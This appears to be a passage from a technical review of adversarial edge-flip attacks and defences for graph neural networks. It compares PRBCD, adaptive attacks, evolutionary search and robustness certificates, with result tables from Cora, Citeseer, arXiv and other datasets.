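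The protection depended heavily on the budget used in training. The table gives misclassification rates on Cora after PGD with cross-entropy.

| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.1% | 18.2% | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| 5% | 27.9% | 22.0% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 32.7% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| 20% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

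A model trained against a 5% attack budget has almost no advantage once the attacker's budget reaches 10%. Training with a 20% budget protects against larger attacks but adds about 3 percentage points to the error rate on clean graphs. Xu and colleagues recommend 10% as a compromise.

These experiments were transductive, so the 1,000 test papers were part of the training graph. According to Gosch and colleagues, the method also used self-training, which trains an ordinary model on the labelled papers and then uses its predictions as labels for all the others. A second model trains on both the real and predicted labels. The predicted labels of the test papers come from the clean graph, so the second model can learn them during training and repeat them under attack.

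Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training by training GCNs on transductive Cora with neither, each alone, and both, then attacking them with PGD at a 10% budget. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other models, on Citeseer, and with a smaller training budget.

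They also pushed the transductive setting to its limit with GPRGNN, a more flexible model. GPRGNN first computes scores from each node's own features and then mixes them over the graph:

Z = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁LH + γ₂L²H + … + γ₁₀L¹⁰H )

H holds the scores computed from the features, and L is the degree-normalised adjacency matrix, so each multiplication by L spreads the scores one step further. The model learns the weights γ, while a GCN's mixing scheme is fixed. If γ₀ is the only nonzero weight, the edges don't affect the model's output.

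After self-training and adversarial training with a budget of 100% of the edges, GPRGNN had 82.0% accuracy on clean Cora. With as many flips as the graph had edges, PGD lowered accuracy only to 81.7%, PRBCD to 81.4% and GreedyRBCD to 80.7%. Gosch and colleagues explain that the model had memorised the predicted label for each paper's features and no longer needed the graph. Near-perfect robustness like this is a reason to check whether training included the test nodes.

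### What remains after the correction

The inductive experiments still use self-training, but only on unlabelled training papers, so it can't leak information about the test papers. The next table gives each model's accuracy on Cora after a PRBCD attack. Adversarial training also used graphs attacked by PRBCD, with a 20% budget.

| Model and training | No attack | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
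| GCN, ordinary | 79.9% | 66.7% | 59.1% | 44.1% |
| GCN, self-training | 80.5% | 68.7% | 62.3% | 48.7% |
| GCN, self-training and adversarial training | 81.0% | 69.0% | 62.9% | 49.1% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 81.9% | 70.7% | 64.4% | 52.0% |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 82.7% | 73.4% | 69.2% | 60.8% |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training | 79.9% | 74.8% | 71.9% | 66.3% |

For the GCN, adversarial training adds at most 0.6 points to what self-training achieves, which is within the variation between runs. The GCN is the model that Xu and colleagues defended, so their 6-point improvement says little about adversarial training itself. (The new experiments used a different attack, loss and data split, so the two gains can't simply be subtracted.)

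For GPRGNN, adversarial training adds 1.4, 2.7 and 5.5 points as the attack budget rises. On Cora ML with a 25% budget, the gain is 14.1 points. So adversarial training can work on graphs, provided the model can change how it uses each node's neighbours.

Local limits in the training attack also affect what GPRGNN learns. When the training attack had only a global budget, the model learned large weights for γ₀ and γ₂ and almost none for the odd steps. Some two-step paths return to the node where they started, so these weights favour a node's own features and suppress its neighbours. This makes sense against an attacker who may replace a whole neighbourhood, but it gives up much of the reason for using a GNN. With LR-BCD as the training attack, the model kept using the graph's structure. Its clean accuracy on Cora was then 82.4%, compared with 79.9% after training with PRBCD, though on PubMed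 the difference was only 0.1 points.

Under each attack, the model trained with that attack is the more accurate one. On Citeseer with a 25% budget, the GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD had 70.1% accuracy under LR-BCD and 60.9% under PRBCD, while the one trained with PRBCD had 68.5% and 64.3%. A defender who sets the wrong limits on the attack therefore risks both training against the wrong attacker and measuring robustness to the wrong attacks.

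Certificates support the finding without relying on the strength of any attack. Gosch and colleagues took majority votes over 100,000 noisy versions of Citeseer and measured the share of papers for which the vote was right and would provably stay the same after any three edge additions. This share was 1.7% for the GCN, 44.1% for ordinary GPRGNN and 70.7% for GPRGNN trained with PRBCD. Part of the difference reflects tolerance to noise, because the noise is heavy and the GCN's vote was right for only 38.3% of papers even without an attack. The PRBCD-trained model also used self-training, and this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from that.

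The results on arXiv are less encouraging. Training with LR-BCD is practical on this dataset, taking about 10 seconds per step and under 20 GB of memory. All the training papers have real labels, so self-training is not used. The table shows accuracy after attacks with a 10% budget, while the models trained against attacks with a 5% budget. APPNP is similar to GPRGNN but has fixed mixing weights.

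| Model | Training attack | No attack | LR-BCD | PRBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN | none | 71.9% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 70.9% | 53.5% | 48.4% |
| GPRGNN | PRBCD | 70.3% | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| APPNP | none | 70.6% | 48.4% | 46.9% |
| APPNP | LR-BCD | 68.2% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| APPNP | PRBCD | 68.2% | 52.6% | 44.7% |

Training with LR-BCD helps APPNP against both attacks but leaves GPRGNN slightly weaker against PRBCD. Training with PRBCD makes both models weaker against PRBCD itself, by 5.9 points for GPRGNN and 2.2 for APPNP. Gosch and colleagues suggest that arXiv's different structure explains this, since even a 1% or 2% budget allows many flips there and already does considerable damage.

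## How must the attack change for a defended or different model?

Most of the results so far come from attacks on a plain GCN. To test another model, a transfer attack computes the flips on a GCN and runs that model on the altered graph. An adaptive attack instead follows the gradient of the defended model itself and works around any part of the defence that blocks or distorts this gradient. Transfer attacks take much less work, but they often make a defence look stronger than it is.

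### The Soft Median under both attacks

A GCN layer averages over a node's neighbours, so a single extreme neighbour can move the result a long way. The Soft Median, which Geisler and colleagues proposed as a defence, first finds the median of the neighbours' values in each dimension. It then takes a weighted average, in which neighbour v gets a weight proportional to

exp( −cᵥ / (T√d) )

Here cᵥ is the neighbour's distance from the median, d is the number of dimensions and T is the temperature. At a very high temperature the result is an ordinary average, and near zero only the neighbour closest to the median counts. An attacker has to control about half of the neighbours to push the result arbitrarily far. But a much smaller shift can still change a prediction, so this property doesn't guarantee robustness.

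Suppose a node has four neighbours with values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the temperature is 0.2. The attacker wants to lower the result by adding a fifth neighbour.

| Added neighbour | Ordinary average | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1.0 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The extreme neighbour does much more damage than the moderate one when the model uses an ordinary average. The Soft Median gives the extreme neighbour a weight of only 0.1%, so the moderate neighbour does more damage there. An attacker who computes the flips on a GCN would therefore pick the wrong edge for a model that uses the Soft Median.

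The same thing happens on real graphs. The next table shows accuracy on Cora ML after PRBCD with a 10% budget. The Soft Median model also uses GDC, the diffusion method described earlier, and loses much of its robustness without it. (For the GCN, the two attacks are separate runs on the same type of model.)

| Model | No attack | Flips computed on a GCN | Flips computed on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
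| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| GDC | 84.2% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| Soft Median with GDC | 82.4% | 75.2% | 69.0% |

The Soft Median model loses 7.2 points under the transfer attack and 13.4 under the direct attack. Its lead over the GCN shrinks from 10.7 points to 5.5, so about half of the apparent benefit came from using flips chosen for another model, and the rest is a real improvement.

Attacking the target model directly can still find less damaging edge flips than transferring flips from a GCN, as happened with GreedyRBCD on GDC, so it is safest to run both attacks and report the lower accuracy.

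On arXiv, a direct attack on GDC is impractical. Geisler and colleagues report 42.0% accuracy for the Soft Median model and 23.5% for a GCN, again with a 10% budget, but they computed the edge flips for both figures on a GCN. A direct attack might reduce the Soft Median model's lead, as it did on Cora ML.

### Seven defences and how to attack them

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested whether the problem was widespread. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven representatives, mostly the best-known in each category. They chose these before running any experiments, to avoid picking easy targets. They left out adversarial training, partly because earlier gains seemed to come from self-training. The table lists the main changes they made to attack each defence.

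| Defence | How it works | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | removes edges between papers with few words in common | none |
| SVD-GCN | replaces the adjacency matrix with a compressed version | replace the compression with a simpler formula |
| RGCN | describes each node by a distribution and gives uncertain features less weight | none for evasion |
| ProGNN | learns a cleaned-up graph during training | use several trained copies of the model, for poisoning |
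| GNNGuard | gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes and removes some | restore the gradient of removed edges and avoid division by tiny numbers |
| GRAND | trains on randomly altered copies of the features | control the randomness of training, for poisoning |
| Soft Median with GDC | gives less weight to neighbours far from the median | compute a gradient for every possible neighbour and start from flips found on a GCN |

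The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and the one on SVD-GCN about three days. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it.

### Getting a usable gradient

PGD and PRBCD need a model whose output changes smoothly as an edge's weight moves between 0 and 1. A GCN meets this condition without modification, but many defences contain steps that don't.

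One such step is a hard threshold. GNNGuard removes an edge if the similarity of its endpoints is below 0.1. Slightly increasing the edge's weight doesn't prevent its removal, so its gradient is zero. Jaccard-GCN has a threshold too, but it compares only the words in the two papers, which edge flips can't alter. It would discard the edge whatever else the attack flipped, so the zero gradient is correct and the search can ignore the edge. GNNGuard repeats its comparison in every layer, using node representations that depend on the edges, so a pair that fails the test now might pass after other flips. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore rearranged the calculation so that these edges still receive a gradient.

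The Soft Median measures distances only to a node's current neighbours, which leaves absent edges without a useful gradient, so the attacker computes distances to all nodes during the search. GDC keeps only the 64 largest weights for each node, and the attacker drops this cut-off as well.

SVD-GCN has a gradient, but it is too unstable to follow. The defence keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, in the form of its leading eigenvectors. This rests on the observation that Nettack's flips mostly affect the weaker patterns. Small changes to the graph can alter the eigenvectors considerably, so Mujkanovic and colleagues avoid differentiating them. If δA is the change to the adjacency matrix, they use the approximation

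compressed(A + δA) ≈ compressed(A) + δA ∘ W, with Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)/2

P is the projection onto the eigenvectors that the defence keeps, and Pᵢᵢ measures how much of a change at node i survives the compression. If Pᵢᵢ is 0.9 and Pⱼⱼ is 0.7, a flip between i and j keeps about 80% of its strength. The weights are fixed, so the gradient is stable, and it steers the attack towards flips that the defence won't filter out. The strongest attacks on SVD-GCN connect nodes of very high degree. On Cora ML, a 2% budget was enough to bring accuracy below 24%, far lower than for an undefended GCN.

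The attacker uses these substitutions only during the search, then has to test the resulting flips on the unmodified defence. A poor substitute weakens the attack, so high accuracy under an adaptive attack is convincing evidence of robustness only if the attacker has also tried other substitutes, losses and step sizes.

### How much robustness remained

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness over a range of budgets. For global attacks, they plotted accuracy against the budget and took the area between this curve and the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that ignores the edges. They stopped where the curve reached the MLP's accuracy, because beyond that point discarding the graph would be the better defence. For local attacks, they used the whole area under the curve.

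On average, adaptive attacks reduced this score by 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. The 40% is a relative drop in the score, not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. If a model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to an MLP's 60%, a 40% lower score means that the model reaches 60% at a budget of 6% instead of 10%. The average covers global and local attacks, for both evasion and poisoning, so it isn't specific to whole-graph evasion.

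Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about level with it. Mujkanovic and colleagues had first tuned the settings of the GCN and, where they could, the defences to make them more robust without lowering their clean accuracy.

GRAND and the Soft Median model kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported. (The paper calls the second model "Soft-Medoid-GCN" here, but the only similar model among the seven is the Soft Median with GDC.) GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora ML, so a result on one graph is weak evidence about another. Even these advantages may be overstated, because researchers have refined attacks on GCNs for years, while the attacks on the defences were new. The estimate for the GCN is therefore probably closer to its true worst case.

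The attacks also used different flips against different defences. Removing edges was especially useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median model, although most flips were still additions. Against GNNGuard, the attacker added edges between nodes with similar features, because such edges get past its filter. A single set of flips is therefore unlikely to work against every defence. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested each model's best global flips on all the other models, the flips designed for a model damaged it most in 15 of 16 cases.

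"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" provides its attacked graphs as a quick test for new defences. If a defence loses its advantage on any of these graphs, it isn't robust, and no new attack is needed to show this. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because SVD-GCN, the weakest of the seven defences in the paper, would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it.

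The same pattern appeared on a larger graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version of Jaccard-GCN for arXiv that compares numerical features instead of words. It was somewhat robust to edge flips transferred from a GCN, but when PRBCD used the defended model's own gradient, that model did slightly worse than the GCN. The only change PRBCD needed was to take the gradient from a different model. The experiment used one random seed, so the small difference from the GCN may be noise, but the defence clearly lost its apparent advantage.

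### A defence that held up at scale

The best result for a defence under direct attack comes from local attacks on PPRGo, a GNN for very large graphs. Geisler and colleagues replaced PPRGo's weighted average with the Soft Median, then ran PRBCD on both the original and the modified model, using each model's own gradient. The table shows the share of target nodes whose predictions changed, with the budget given as a percentage of the target's edges.

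| Graph | PPRGo, 25% | With Soft Median, 25% | PPRGo, 100% | With Soft Median, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 31.7% | 20.8% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Products | 85.8% | 8.3% | 95.0% | 25.0% |
| Papers100M | 92.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% | 30.0% |

On Products, an attacker with a 25% budget succeeds about a tenth as often against the Soft Median version of PPRGo as against ordinary PPRGo. The defence lowers accuracy on the clean graph only slightly, from 75.7% to 74.9%.

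The GDC and PPRGo versions of the defence are tested with the same attack, but a standard attack may work better on one than the other. Geisler and colleagues designed both the defence and the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues, including Geisler, later found stronger attacks on the GDC version but did not test the PPRGo version.

### Graph transformers

A graph transformer combines information from all the nodes in a graph, not just from neighbours, using learned weights called attention. Ordinary attention ignores the edges, so most graph transformers add positional encodings, which are numbers that describe where a node lies in the graph. Many of these encodings are defined only for graphs in which every edge is either present or absent, so PGD and PRBCD can't use them directly.

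Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, developed replacements for five such models. They wanted each replacement to give the same output as the original whenever every edge is either present or absent, and to change its output continuously in between, with a gradient almost everywhere. It also should not add much to the running time or memory use.

Graphormer, for example, stores one learned vector for each possible degree and one learned number for each possible distance between two nodes, counted in steps along the shortest path. It has no entry for a node with degree 3.4, so Foth and colleagues interpolate, using 60% of the entry for degree 3 and 40% of the entry for degree 4.

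The distance calculation treats an edge with weight w as having length 1/w. An ordinary edge has length 1, an edge with weight 0.4 has length 2.5, and an absent edge is infinitely long. If two nodes are three ordinary edges apart and the attacker gives a direct link between them a flip probability of p, that link has length 1/p, so it shortens the distance between them only when p is greater than 1/3.

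| p | Length of the new link | Distance between the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a distance of 2.5, the model uses the average of its entries for 2 and 3. As intended, the rule keeps an unlikely edge from changing the distances much, but it also makes the gradient of the distance with respect to p zero while p is small. PRBCD starts every new pair with p close to zero, so if a path already connects two nodes, the first gradient for a link between them comes only from the change in their degrees. PRBCD may therefore drop a valuable shortcut from the block before its effect on distances appears in the gradient.

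SAN (Spectral Attention Network) uses separate attention weights for pairs of nodes with an edge and pairs without one. A fractional edge belongs partly to both groups. Within each group, Foth and colleagues calculate the attention as

αᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ exp(wᵢⱼ) / Σₖ pᵢₖ exp(wᵢₖ)

where w is the model's raw attention score. For connected pairs, pᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge, and for unconnected pairs it is one minus that weight. An edge with weight 1 therefore counts fully in one group and not at all in the other, exactly as in the original model.

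SAN's positional encodings are harder to handle, because they come from eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and degrees. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and the gradient becomes unstable when two eigenvalues are close together. Foth and colleagues use a standard approximation for small changes. If the Laplacian changes by δL, the eigenvalue λᵢ with eigenvector uᵢ changes by about

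δλᵢ ≈ uᵢᵀ δL uᵢ

and a similar formula gives the change in the eigenvectors. These formulas start from the clean graph and become less accurate as the flips accumulate. With many flips, the replacement no longer matches the original model exactly, even if every edge is present or absent.

The other three models need less work. GRIT uses the probabilities of short random walks, which are already defined for fractional edges. GPS combines ordinary message passing with attention over all nodes, and its Laplacian encodings can use the same approximation as SAN's. Polynormer has no positional encodings, and its attention between neighbours can use the same rule as SAN's attention.

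### What the attacks on transformers found

Foth and colleagues ran PRBCD on each transformer with these replacements and compared it with flips transferred from a GCN. They also tried a random search with the same number of model runs. Each test covered 50 graphs and four random seeds. The graphs were small, with averages between 24 and 131 nodes, because the computation most graph transformers need grows with the square of the number of nodes.

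CLUSTER was the only dataset that involved classifying nodes. Its synthetic graphs contain six groups of nodes, with one labelled node in each group, and the model has to assign all the others. The adaptive attacks were the strongest except at the smallest budgets, and most of their flips involved the labelled nodes, where a few flips can mislead the model about a whole group. But transferred flips also worked well, so the CLUSTER results are stronger evidence that the task is fragile than that adaptive attacks are needed. At small budgets, the transformers were more robust than the ordinary GNNs in the comparison.

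In the other datasets, each graph has a single label, so the attacker doesn't have to divide a shared budget among many predictions. On Reddit Threads, where the task is to classify whether a thread is a discussion, adaptive attacks were much stronger than the alternatives for every transformer except SAN. Flips transferred from a GCN damaged SAN more than flips chosen with SAN's own gradient. Foth and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector approximation may add noise or make the search harder.

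They also attacked models that detect fake news from the way people share it. Each graph is a tree of retweets, and the attacker adds users from other trees, as if those accounts had shared the story too. During the search, an added user may be only partly connected to the tree. The probability that user i belongs to it is

pᵢ = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − Aᵢⱼ′ pⱼ)

where A′ is the matrix of fractional edges and the product runs over the user's possible neighbours. With two possible links to the original tree, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The model then gives the user 70% of the normal weight.

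Changing about 2% of the edges in this way could halve a transformer's accuracy, and a GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. SAN was surprisingly robust, but the Reddit Threads result suggests this may be partly because the attack was weak, although Foth and colleagues also tried flips transferred from the other models. Flips computed on one transformer generally transferred better to another than flips computed on a GCN did, and were sometimes the strongest attack.

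Whether transformers or GNNs are more robust depends on the dataset, so these results don't show that either is more robust in general. It can also depend on how the models are trained. With ordinary training, Graphormer was one of the weakest transformers in these tests, but after adversarial training it was much more robust than a GCN trained the same way, on both fake-news datasets and under adaptive attack.

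### Language models that read graphs

Some newer systems feed a large language model a graph together with the text of each node. *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them. LLaGA turns a node's neighbourhood into a sequence for the language model, while GraphPrompter and GraphTranslator first process the neighbourhood with a GNN. Running a language model repeatedly during the search would take a lot of compute, so the researchers computed PRBCD's flips on a GCN and transferred them to these systems. The table shows accuracy before and after the global attack. For Products, it uses a subset with about 54,000 nodes.

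| Dataset | LLaGA | GraphPrompter | GraphTranslator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8% → 74.9% | 67.7% → 64.9% | 24.5% → 19.0% |
| PubMed | 89.0% → 81.9% | 94.4% → 94.3% | 64.1% → 57.9% |
| Products | 73.1% → 63.5% | 80.0% → 79.2% | 24.6% → 18.6% |
| arXiv | 73.2% → 45.7% | 72.7% → 70.8% | 15.4% → 15.5% |

LLaGA's accuracy fell by 27.5 points on arXiv, so using a language model does not necessarily protect against edge flips. (Zhang and colleagues report the drop as 37.55%, relative to the original accuracy.) GraphTranslator was so inaccurate on three of the datasets before the attack that its results there provide little evidence about robustness.

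GraphPrompter's small accuracy losses have at least two possible explanations. It may rely mainly on the text and make little use of the edges. On PubMed, replacing a few words with similar ones lowered its accuracy to 72.2%, while the edge flips hardly affected it. Alternatively, it may use the edges differently from a GCN, in which case other flips could do more damage. The transfer attack results fit both explanations. One quick check would be to remove all the edges. If accuracy stays the same, the model doesn't need them. If it falls, testing the robustness claim requires a direct attack, at least through the GNN part of the system.

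### When a transfer attack is the right test

Researchers still use PRBCD in transfer attacks, for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues did so to save computing time. Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark also computes the flips on a separate GCN, and the 2026 work on the GPR-GAE purifier does so for the arXiv dataset because a direct attack needs too much memory. These examples don't show how common the practice is, but they show that readers can tell little about the strength of a recent paper's test just from its use of PRBCD, and also need to know which model's gradient the attack followed.

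A transfer attack is a reasonable test of what an attacker without the model's weights could do, and Mujkanovic and colleagues accept it for that purpose. It is misleading as an estimate of worst-case robustness. Even for an attacker without the weights, a plain GCN may be a poor substitute for the target. The results for graph transformers suggest that an attacker who knows the general type of model can do better by training a similar one.

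### Attacking before and after training

An attacker who can change the graph both before and after training can combine poisoning with evasion. Erdogan and colleagues used PRBCD for both, splitting a 5% budget equally. The attacker knows the type of model but not its trained weights, and computes the flips on substitute models. The poisoning part follows the gradient through training, and in one version also accounts for the later evasion attack. On PubMed, a GCN's accuracy fell from 78% to 41% with evasion alone, 12% with poisoning alone and 3% with both. PubMed is an easy target for poisoning because only 60 of its 19,717 papers have labels for training. The combination isn't always better. Against GAT, a GNN that uses attention, evasion alone lowered accuracy on Cora from 69% to 22%, while the combined attack lowered it to 29%. When the test papers joined the graph only after training,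 poisoning alone was much weaker, lowering a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 68% instead of 46%. The combined attack still lowered it to 30%, compared with 42% for evasion alone.

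## How close do these attacks come to the strongest possible one?

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, because it may have missed a better set of flips. To show that accuracy cannot fall below some level, a defender needs a certificate, which is a proof that covers every permitted set of flips. The worst case therefore lies between two numbers:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

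PRBCD can miss a large part of the possible damage. EvA, an evolutionary search from 2025, lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points more than PRBCD on average. Certified accuracy, the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions provably cannot change within the attack budget, is a lower bound on accuracy under the strongest attack. For an ordinary GCN at the usual budgets, this bound is too weak to show how close PRBCD comes to that attack.

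### What certificates can prove

An exact verifier checks one node at a time and determines whether any permitted attack can change the model's prediction for it. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents one called GNNev. It assigns a yes-or-no variable to each edge the attacker may flip and adds constraints that describe the budget and each layer of the model. A final constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the class the model originally chose. Any solution to these constraints is an attack, and if there is no solution, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

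Exact verification takes a lot of computation because the number of variables can grow with the square of the number of nodes near the target. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* tests its exact verifier, RobLight, with budgets of one to five flips. In EvA's experiments on Cora ML, a 5% budget is roughly 76 flips.

Certificates that take less computation give weaker guarantees. Some relax the constraints, and their result can be inconclusive even when the node is safe. Others apply to a majority vote over noisy copies of the graph, and their guarantees hold only with high probability. These certificates can leave a wide range of possible worst-case accuracies. In the Citeseer experiment by Gosch and colleagues, if an attacker may add three edges for each paper separately, the worst-case accuracy of the GCN's majority vote is between 1.7%,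 its certified accuracy, and 38.3%, its clean accuracy.

A global attack adds another difficulty, because all the nodes share one budget. Suppose that one flip can change paper A's prediction and a different flip can change paper B's, but no single flip changes both. With a budget of one, neither paper has a certificate of its own, yet one of the two predictions must survive. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses this fact to improve the lower bound. Adding up separate certificates lets the attacker use a different graph against each node, while a collective certificate requires one graph for all of them:

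Σᵢ min_G sᵢ(G) ≤ min_G Σᵢ sᵢ(G)

Here sᵢ(G) is 1 if node i keeps its prediction on the attacked graph G and 0 otherwise. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

Some certificates cover many more flips by changing the model. *AGNNCert* (2025) divides the graph into subgraphs, classifies a node on each, and takes a vote. If each edge belongs to only one subgraph, m flips can change at most m votes, so a class that leads by more than 2m votes still wins. For node classification, the paper reports guarantees against up to 200 changes. More subgraphs allow larger guarantees but lower the accuracy on the clean graph. The guarantees don't apply to an ordinary GCN.

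Edge flips cannot change the accuracy of a model that ignores edges, so a certificate that guarantees less than that accuracy is of little use. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) compared certificates against poisoning and found that the certified accuracy of PGNNCert, a rival method, fell below this level. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes certified methods as limited to "restricted attack models and modest budgets".

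### Where gradients go wrong

In the five-paper example, the slope overestimated the damage from a flip but had the right sign. The sign can also be wrong. For example, suppose a theory paper in the same one-layer model has no neighbours and a feature of 1.0, and the model now predicts "theory" when the score is above 0.99. The attacker can link the paper to A, B or C, each of which already has two neighbours. A has a feature of 1.5, and B and C each have a feature of 1.2.

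| New links | Score estimated from the slope | True score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.000 | right |
| A | 0.866 | 1.030 | right |
| A, with weight 0.25 | 0.967 | 0.986 | wrong |
| B | 0.693 | 0.924 | wrong |
| C | 0.693 | 0.924 | wrong |
| B and C | 0.386 | 1.026 | right |

**The slope can have the wrong sign.** The slope for A is negative, but adding the full link raises the score. A new link of weight p reduces the weight of the paper's own feature to 1/(1 + p). This falls fastest when p is near zero, so the slope at zero overstates how much weight the feature loses when the full link is added.

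**Two flips can undo each other.** B and C each cause an error alone, but the prediction is right again with both. The first link halves the weight of the paper's own feature, which reduces that feature's contribution by 0.50, while the new neighbour adds only 0.42. The second link reduces it by just 0.17 more and raises the neighbours' contribution to 0.69.

**Some errors occur only with fractional edges.** The link to A causes an error at a weight of about 0.25. An attack on the relaxed problem can settle on that weight, but its final step must either add the link in full or leave it out, and the prediction is right in both cases. The damage lost in converting the relaxed solution back to a real graph is the relaxation error.

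PRBCD avoids part of the problem because it recomputes the slopes at every step. Once B is fully in place, the slope for C changes sign, so the attack would no longer choose C. Recomputing doesn't help with A, because its slope correctly describes the effect of a small change in weight but not the effect of a whole edge.

*EvA* looked for the first two problems in a two-layer GCN on Cora ML. For each node, the researchers randomly sampled possible edge flips involving it and compared the gradients with the actual effects of making those flips, one at a time and two at a time. They found several cases of both problems for every node, with both the tanh margin and cross-entropy. But each node has 2,809 possible flips, and the researchers don't report how often the problems occur. The test therefore shows that misleading gradients exist throughout the graph, but not how much they reduce the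 damage PRBCD does.

An earlier fix is integrated gradients, which Wu and colleagues applied to graph attacks in 2019. The attacker averages slopes along a path from the original value to the flipped one, instead of using only the slope at the starting point. For A, averaging over all weights from 0 to 1 gives the exact increase, 0.030. But each estimate takes several gradient computations, and estimates for single flips still don't show how flips combine, so B and C would each still look useful.

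### How EvA searches

Dai and colleagues had included a genetic search similar to EvA in their 2018 paper, but only as a baseline, and it was weaker than gradient attacks. EvA works as follows:

1. Create 1,024 random candidates. Each is a list of node pairs to flip, with as many entries as the budget allows. At least one node in every pair must be a target.
2. Run the model on each candidate's graph and measure its accuracy on the target nodes. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker.
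3. Choose parents by drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one.
4. Combine two parents by joining pieces of their lists. With one cut in the middle, the parents (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) produce (1, 2, 7, 8). EvA makes 30 cuts.
5. Mutate the new lists by replacing each entry with a 1% probability. One node in the replacement pair must be a target that the model still classifies correctly.
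6. Keep the best old candidates alongside the new ones, and return to step 2. The usual number of rounds is 500.

Every candidate is a real graph within the budget, so the search never needs a projection or a final random draw. If a list contains the same pair twice, it uses less than the full budget.

EvA can use accuracy directly as its score because nothing has to be differentiable. Accuracy works less well for a single target, where all unsuccessful candidates would score the same, so EvA uses the tanh margin for local attacks. For global attacks, accuracy gave the best results, the tanh margin was close behind, and cross-entropy was much worse.

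The next table separates the effects of the two main changes to the older genetic search. It shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora ML, which is 81.1% without an attack.

| Search | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' version | 80.7% | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| with targeted mutation | 78.5% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| with accuracy as the score | 75.1% | 54.0% | 48.3% |
| with both (EvA) | 74.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% |

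Another table in the same paper lists the second row's figures as the results of Dai and colleagues' version, so the starting point is uncertain. Most of the improvement comes from using accuracy as the score. Targeted mutation then adds little at a 5% budget, but another 6.3 points at 10%. Evolutionary search can evidently waste its budget on nodes that are already misclassified, as PGD does with cross-entropy.

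An attacker can also target something other than accuracy, such as the number of nodes that have a certificate. On Cora ML, a 5% budget brought the certified accuracy of an adversarially trained GPRGNN below the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. The accuracy of its noisy vote stayed the same, so checking accuracy on labelled nodes would not reveal the attack. This doesn't disprove the certificates, which covered up to three edge deletions, because the attacker changed many more edges before the defender computed them.

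### How much more damage EvA does

The main experiments are inductive, with 10% of the nodes as targets and five data splits. The budget is a percentage of the edges that touch at least one target. Each cell shows accuracy in percent after PRBCD, then after EvA.

| Graph and model | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML, GCN | 76.4 / 74.8 | 66.5 / 53.0 | 58.5 / 42.0 | 47.2 / 35.4 |
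| Cora ML, GAT | 70.1 / 64.2 | 58.6 / 41.0 | 49.6 / 15.3 | 36.9 / 8.1 |
| Cora ML, APPNP | 78.7 / 76.7 | 68.8 / 56.5 | 61.6 / 49.3 | 50.0 / 41.4 |
| Cora ML, GPRGNN | 75.0 / 72.5 | 64.8 / 51.5 | 57.9 / 42.2 | 48.7 / 34.5 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 87.4 / 86.7 | 81.0 / 72.7 | 74.3 / 58.3 | 67.6 / 44.3 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 84.5 / 81.5 | 76.6 / 67.1 | 70.0 / 51.2 | 63.2 / 27.6 |
| Citeseer, APPNP | 87.3 / 86.9 | 81.8 / 74.3 | 76.6 / 65.0 | 69.3 / 54.8 |
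| Citeseer, GPRGNN | 88.5 / 87.3 | 82.0 / 73.5 | 77.1 / 61.4 | 69.6 / 50.1 |
| PubMed, GCN | 75.0 / 72.6 | 64.2 / 56.2 | 55.5 / 42.9 | 43.9 / 39.1 |
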